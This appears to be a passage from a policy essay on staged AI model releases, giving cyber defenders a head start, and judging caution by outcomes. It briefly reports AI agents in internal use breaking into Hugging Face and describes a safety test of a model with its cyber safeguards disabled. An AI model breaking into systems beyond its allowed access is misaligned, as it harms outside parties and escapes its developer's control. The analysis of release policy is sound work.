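| Form of release | Examples | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | GPT-6.1 Astra | Retrain the model, or never release it |
| Hosted access for chosen users | Mythos 5.1, Astra's strongest cyber functions | Cut off any user, or widen access |
| Hosted access for everyone, with some functions blocked | Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Change the safeguards, or switch the model off |
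| Hosted access for everyone, with few limits | None of these cases | Add safeguards, or switch the model off |
| Weights of a weaker version published | GPT-2 until November 2019 | Hold back the stronger version |
| Full weights or methods published | GPT-2 from November 2019, gpt-oss, the H5N1 papers | Hold back the next model or paper |

A developer that uses a model internally or provides hosted access can still stop, but it loses that option for the model once it publishes the weights. Waiting for information is therefore most valuable just before the weights are published, and a developer that expects to learn more soon can often release the model on its own servers in the meantime.

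Even a model in the top row of the table can do harm outside the company, as happened when agents in internal use broke into Hugging Face. If someone steals a model's weights, it moves straight to the bottom row. Users of a hosted model can also train a copy on its answers, and the developer can't switch off that copy even if it shuts down the original.

Commey notes that hosted access excludes users who can't afford it or don't qualify, and requires others to show the provider their private data. A developer may also find it commercially difficult to withdraw a model once customers depend on it. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models a firm that can choose between cheap, reversible updates and costly major changes. Debt doesn't affect the timing of the cheap updates but can distort the major changes, which suggests that outsiders should look hardest at a developer's finances when the developer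 is about to do something irreversible.

### A head start for defenders

In cybersecurity, developers have a reason to choose who gets a model first, because the same abilities help people repair software and attack it. *The Oracle's Gambit* models this choice as a game with three players. A laboratory decides how many weeks defenders can use a new model before it is released to everyone. A defender and an attacker then race to find the same software flaws, which the defender wants to repair and the attacker wants to exploit.

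The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study the patch to work out what the flaw was. Each player attempts one step a week, and the chance of success depends on which model they have.

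A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The times below are the sums of these averages for a single flaw, using the paper's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 (the old model) and Claude Mythos Preview (the new one).

| Who has the new model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
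| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker's times don't account for the shortcut of studying the patch. Giving everyone the new model speeds up both sides but widens the attacker's lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. The defender gets ahead only when it has the new model and the attacker still has the old one. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't give the defender that advantage, so the paper recommends controlling who gets access first rather than imposing a complete embargo.

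The laboratory's payoff from a head start of *W* weeks is

(defender's welfare) − *c* × *W*,

where *c* is the cost of withholding the model from the public for a week. The laboratory should extend the head start as long as another week adds more than *c* to the defender's welfare. A larger jump in ability between the models justifies a longer head start, and a higher weekly cost justifies a shorter one.

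Damage is measured on a scale where an exploited, unpatched flaw does 1 per week. With two flaws and *c* at 0.05, the best head start is 24 weeks. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48, against a loss of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, and reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

The number of days is therefore not a reliable basis for planning. According to the paper, no public data show the cost of withholding, so the value of *c* is an assumption. The chances of success are estimates by five simulated experts, all run on the same language model. Varying those estimates within their range of uncertainty still favoured some head start in 80% to 95% of cases, which supports giving a head start more strongly than it supports any particular length.

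Restricted release also has some practical support. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

The game leaves out attackers who get an equivalent model elsewhere during the head start. Commey includes them. In Commey's model, the head start succeeds if the chosen defenders finish their work before both the public release and the moment when attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate *μ* per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate *λ*, the chance of success with a head start of *τ* years is

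*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Commey's baseline *λ* is 0.95, so attackers take a little over a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average, a head start of 168 days succeeds 73% of the time. Doubling the head start raises the chance only to 80%, because the longer defenders take, the more likely attackers are to find a substitute first. If defenders need a year on average, 168 days succeeds only 30% of the time. Helping defenders work faster may then do more good than giving them more time.

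Defenders also need a reason to use their head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that repairs its software during a head start and must pay for some of the harm if attackers get in. Higher liability makes the bank put more effort into repairs, but attackers who expect the repairs hurry to strike first. Full liability is therefore best only if the head start is long enough. Because a longer head start makes everyone else wait, a shorter one with partial liability may be better.

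Blocking functions in Fable and Astra reduces that cost, which is *c* in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Ordinary customers can write documents and programs with the new model while only vetted defenders have its full cyber abilities. Because *c* then covers only the lost cyber uses, the defenders' head start can be longer than if the whole model were delayed.

### Judging caution by what happened next

No known catastrophe followed any of these releases. This is almost no evidence that caution worked, as its supporters could argue, or that there was nothing to fear, as critics could.

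Suppose that in the running example an observer thinks it equally likely that a precaution removed 80% of the danger or none of it. A release without a catastrophe had a 99.99% chance if the precaution worked and a 99.95% chance if it did nothing. Seeing no catastrophe therefore raises the observer's belief in the precaution from 50% to

0.9999/(0.9999 + 0.9995) ≈ 50.01%.

It would take about 7,500 uneventful releases, each with the same independent risk, to make the odds 20 to 1 in the precaution's favour.

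Once a model has been released in full, a lack of harm is evidence about how dangerous it was. The years since November 2019 are good evidence that GPT-2 was not the start of a catastrophe, but OpenAI had to decide in February 2019, when it knew less. A good precaution against a rare danger nearly always looks unnecessary afterwards. In the running example, waiting for a perfect test is clearly the right decision, yet 1,999 times out of 2,000 the test will find that the model was safe, and the developer will have lost 10 without preventing any harm.

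The H5N1 dispute can't settle the matter either. Both papers appeared in full, so nobody can credit the lack of a pandemic to the cuts that the board first wanted. For GPT-6.1 Astra there is no outcome to observe, because the public never used it. A disaster also wouldn't prove that a release was a mistake. If a developer had good grounds to put the danger at 1 in 20,000, releasing the model was right by expected value, even if it later causes a disaster.

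Tests that compare a model with and without its restrictions are more informative. About two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a version with its cyber safeguards switched off. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* says that the model had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password from a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. The result shows that OpenAI was restricting a real ability, but not that the model could steal from a real company unnoticed, because the simulated network was smaller than a real one and had no security staff watching it. Repeating the test with the public version's safeguards on would show how much of that ability they block, without waiting to see whether a catastrophe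 happens.
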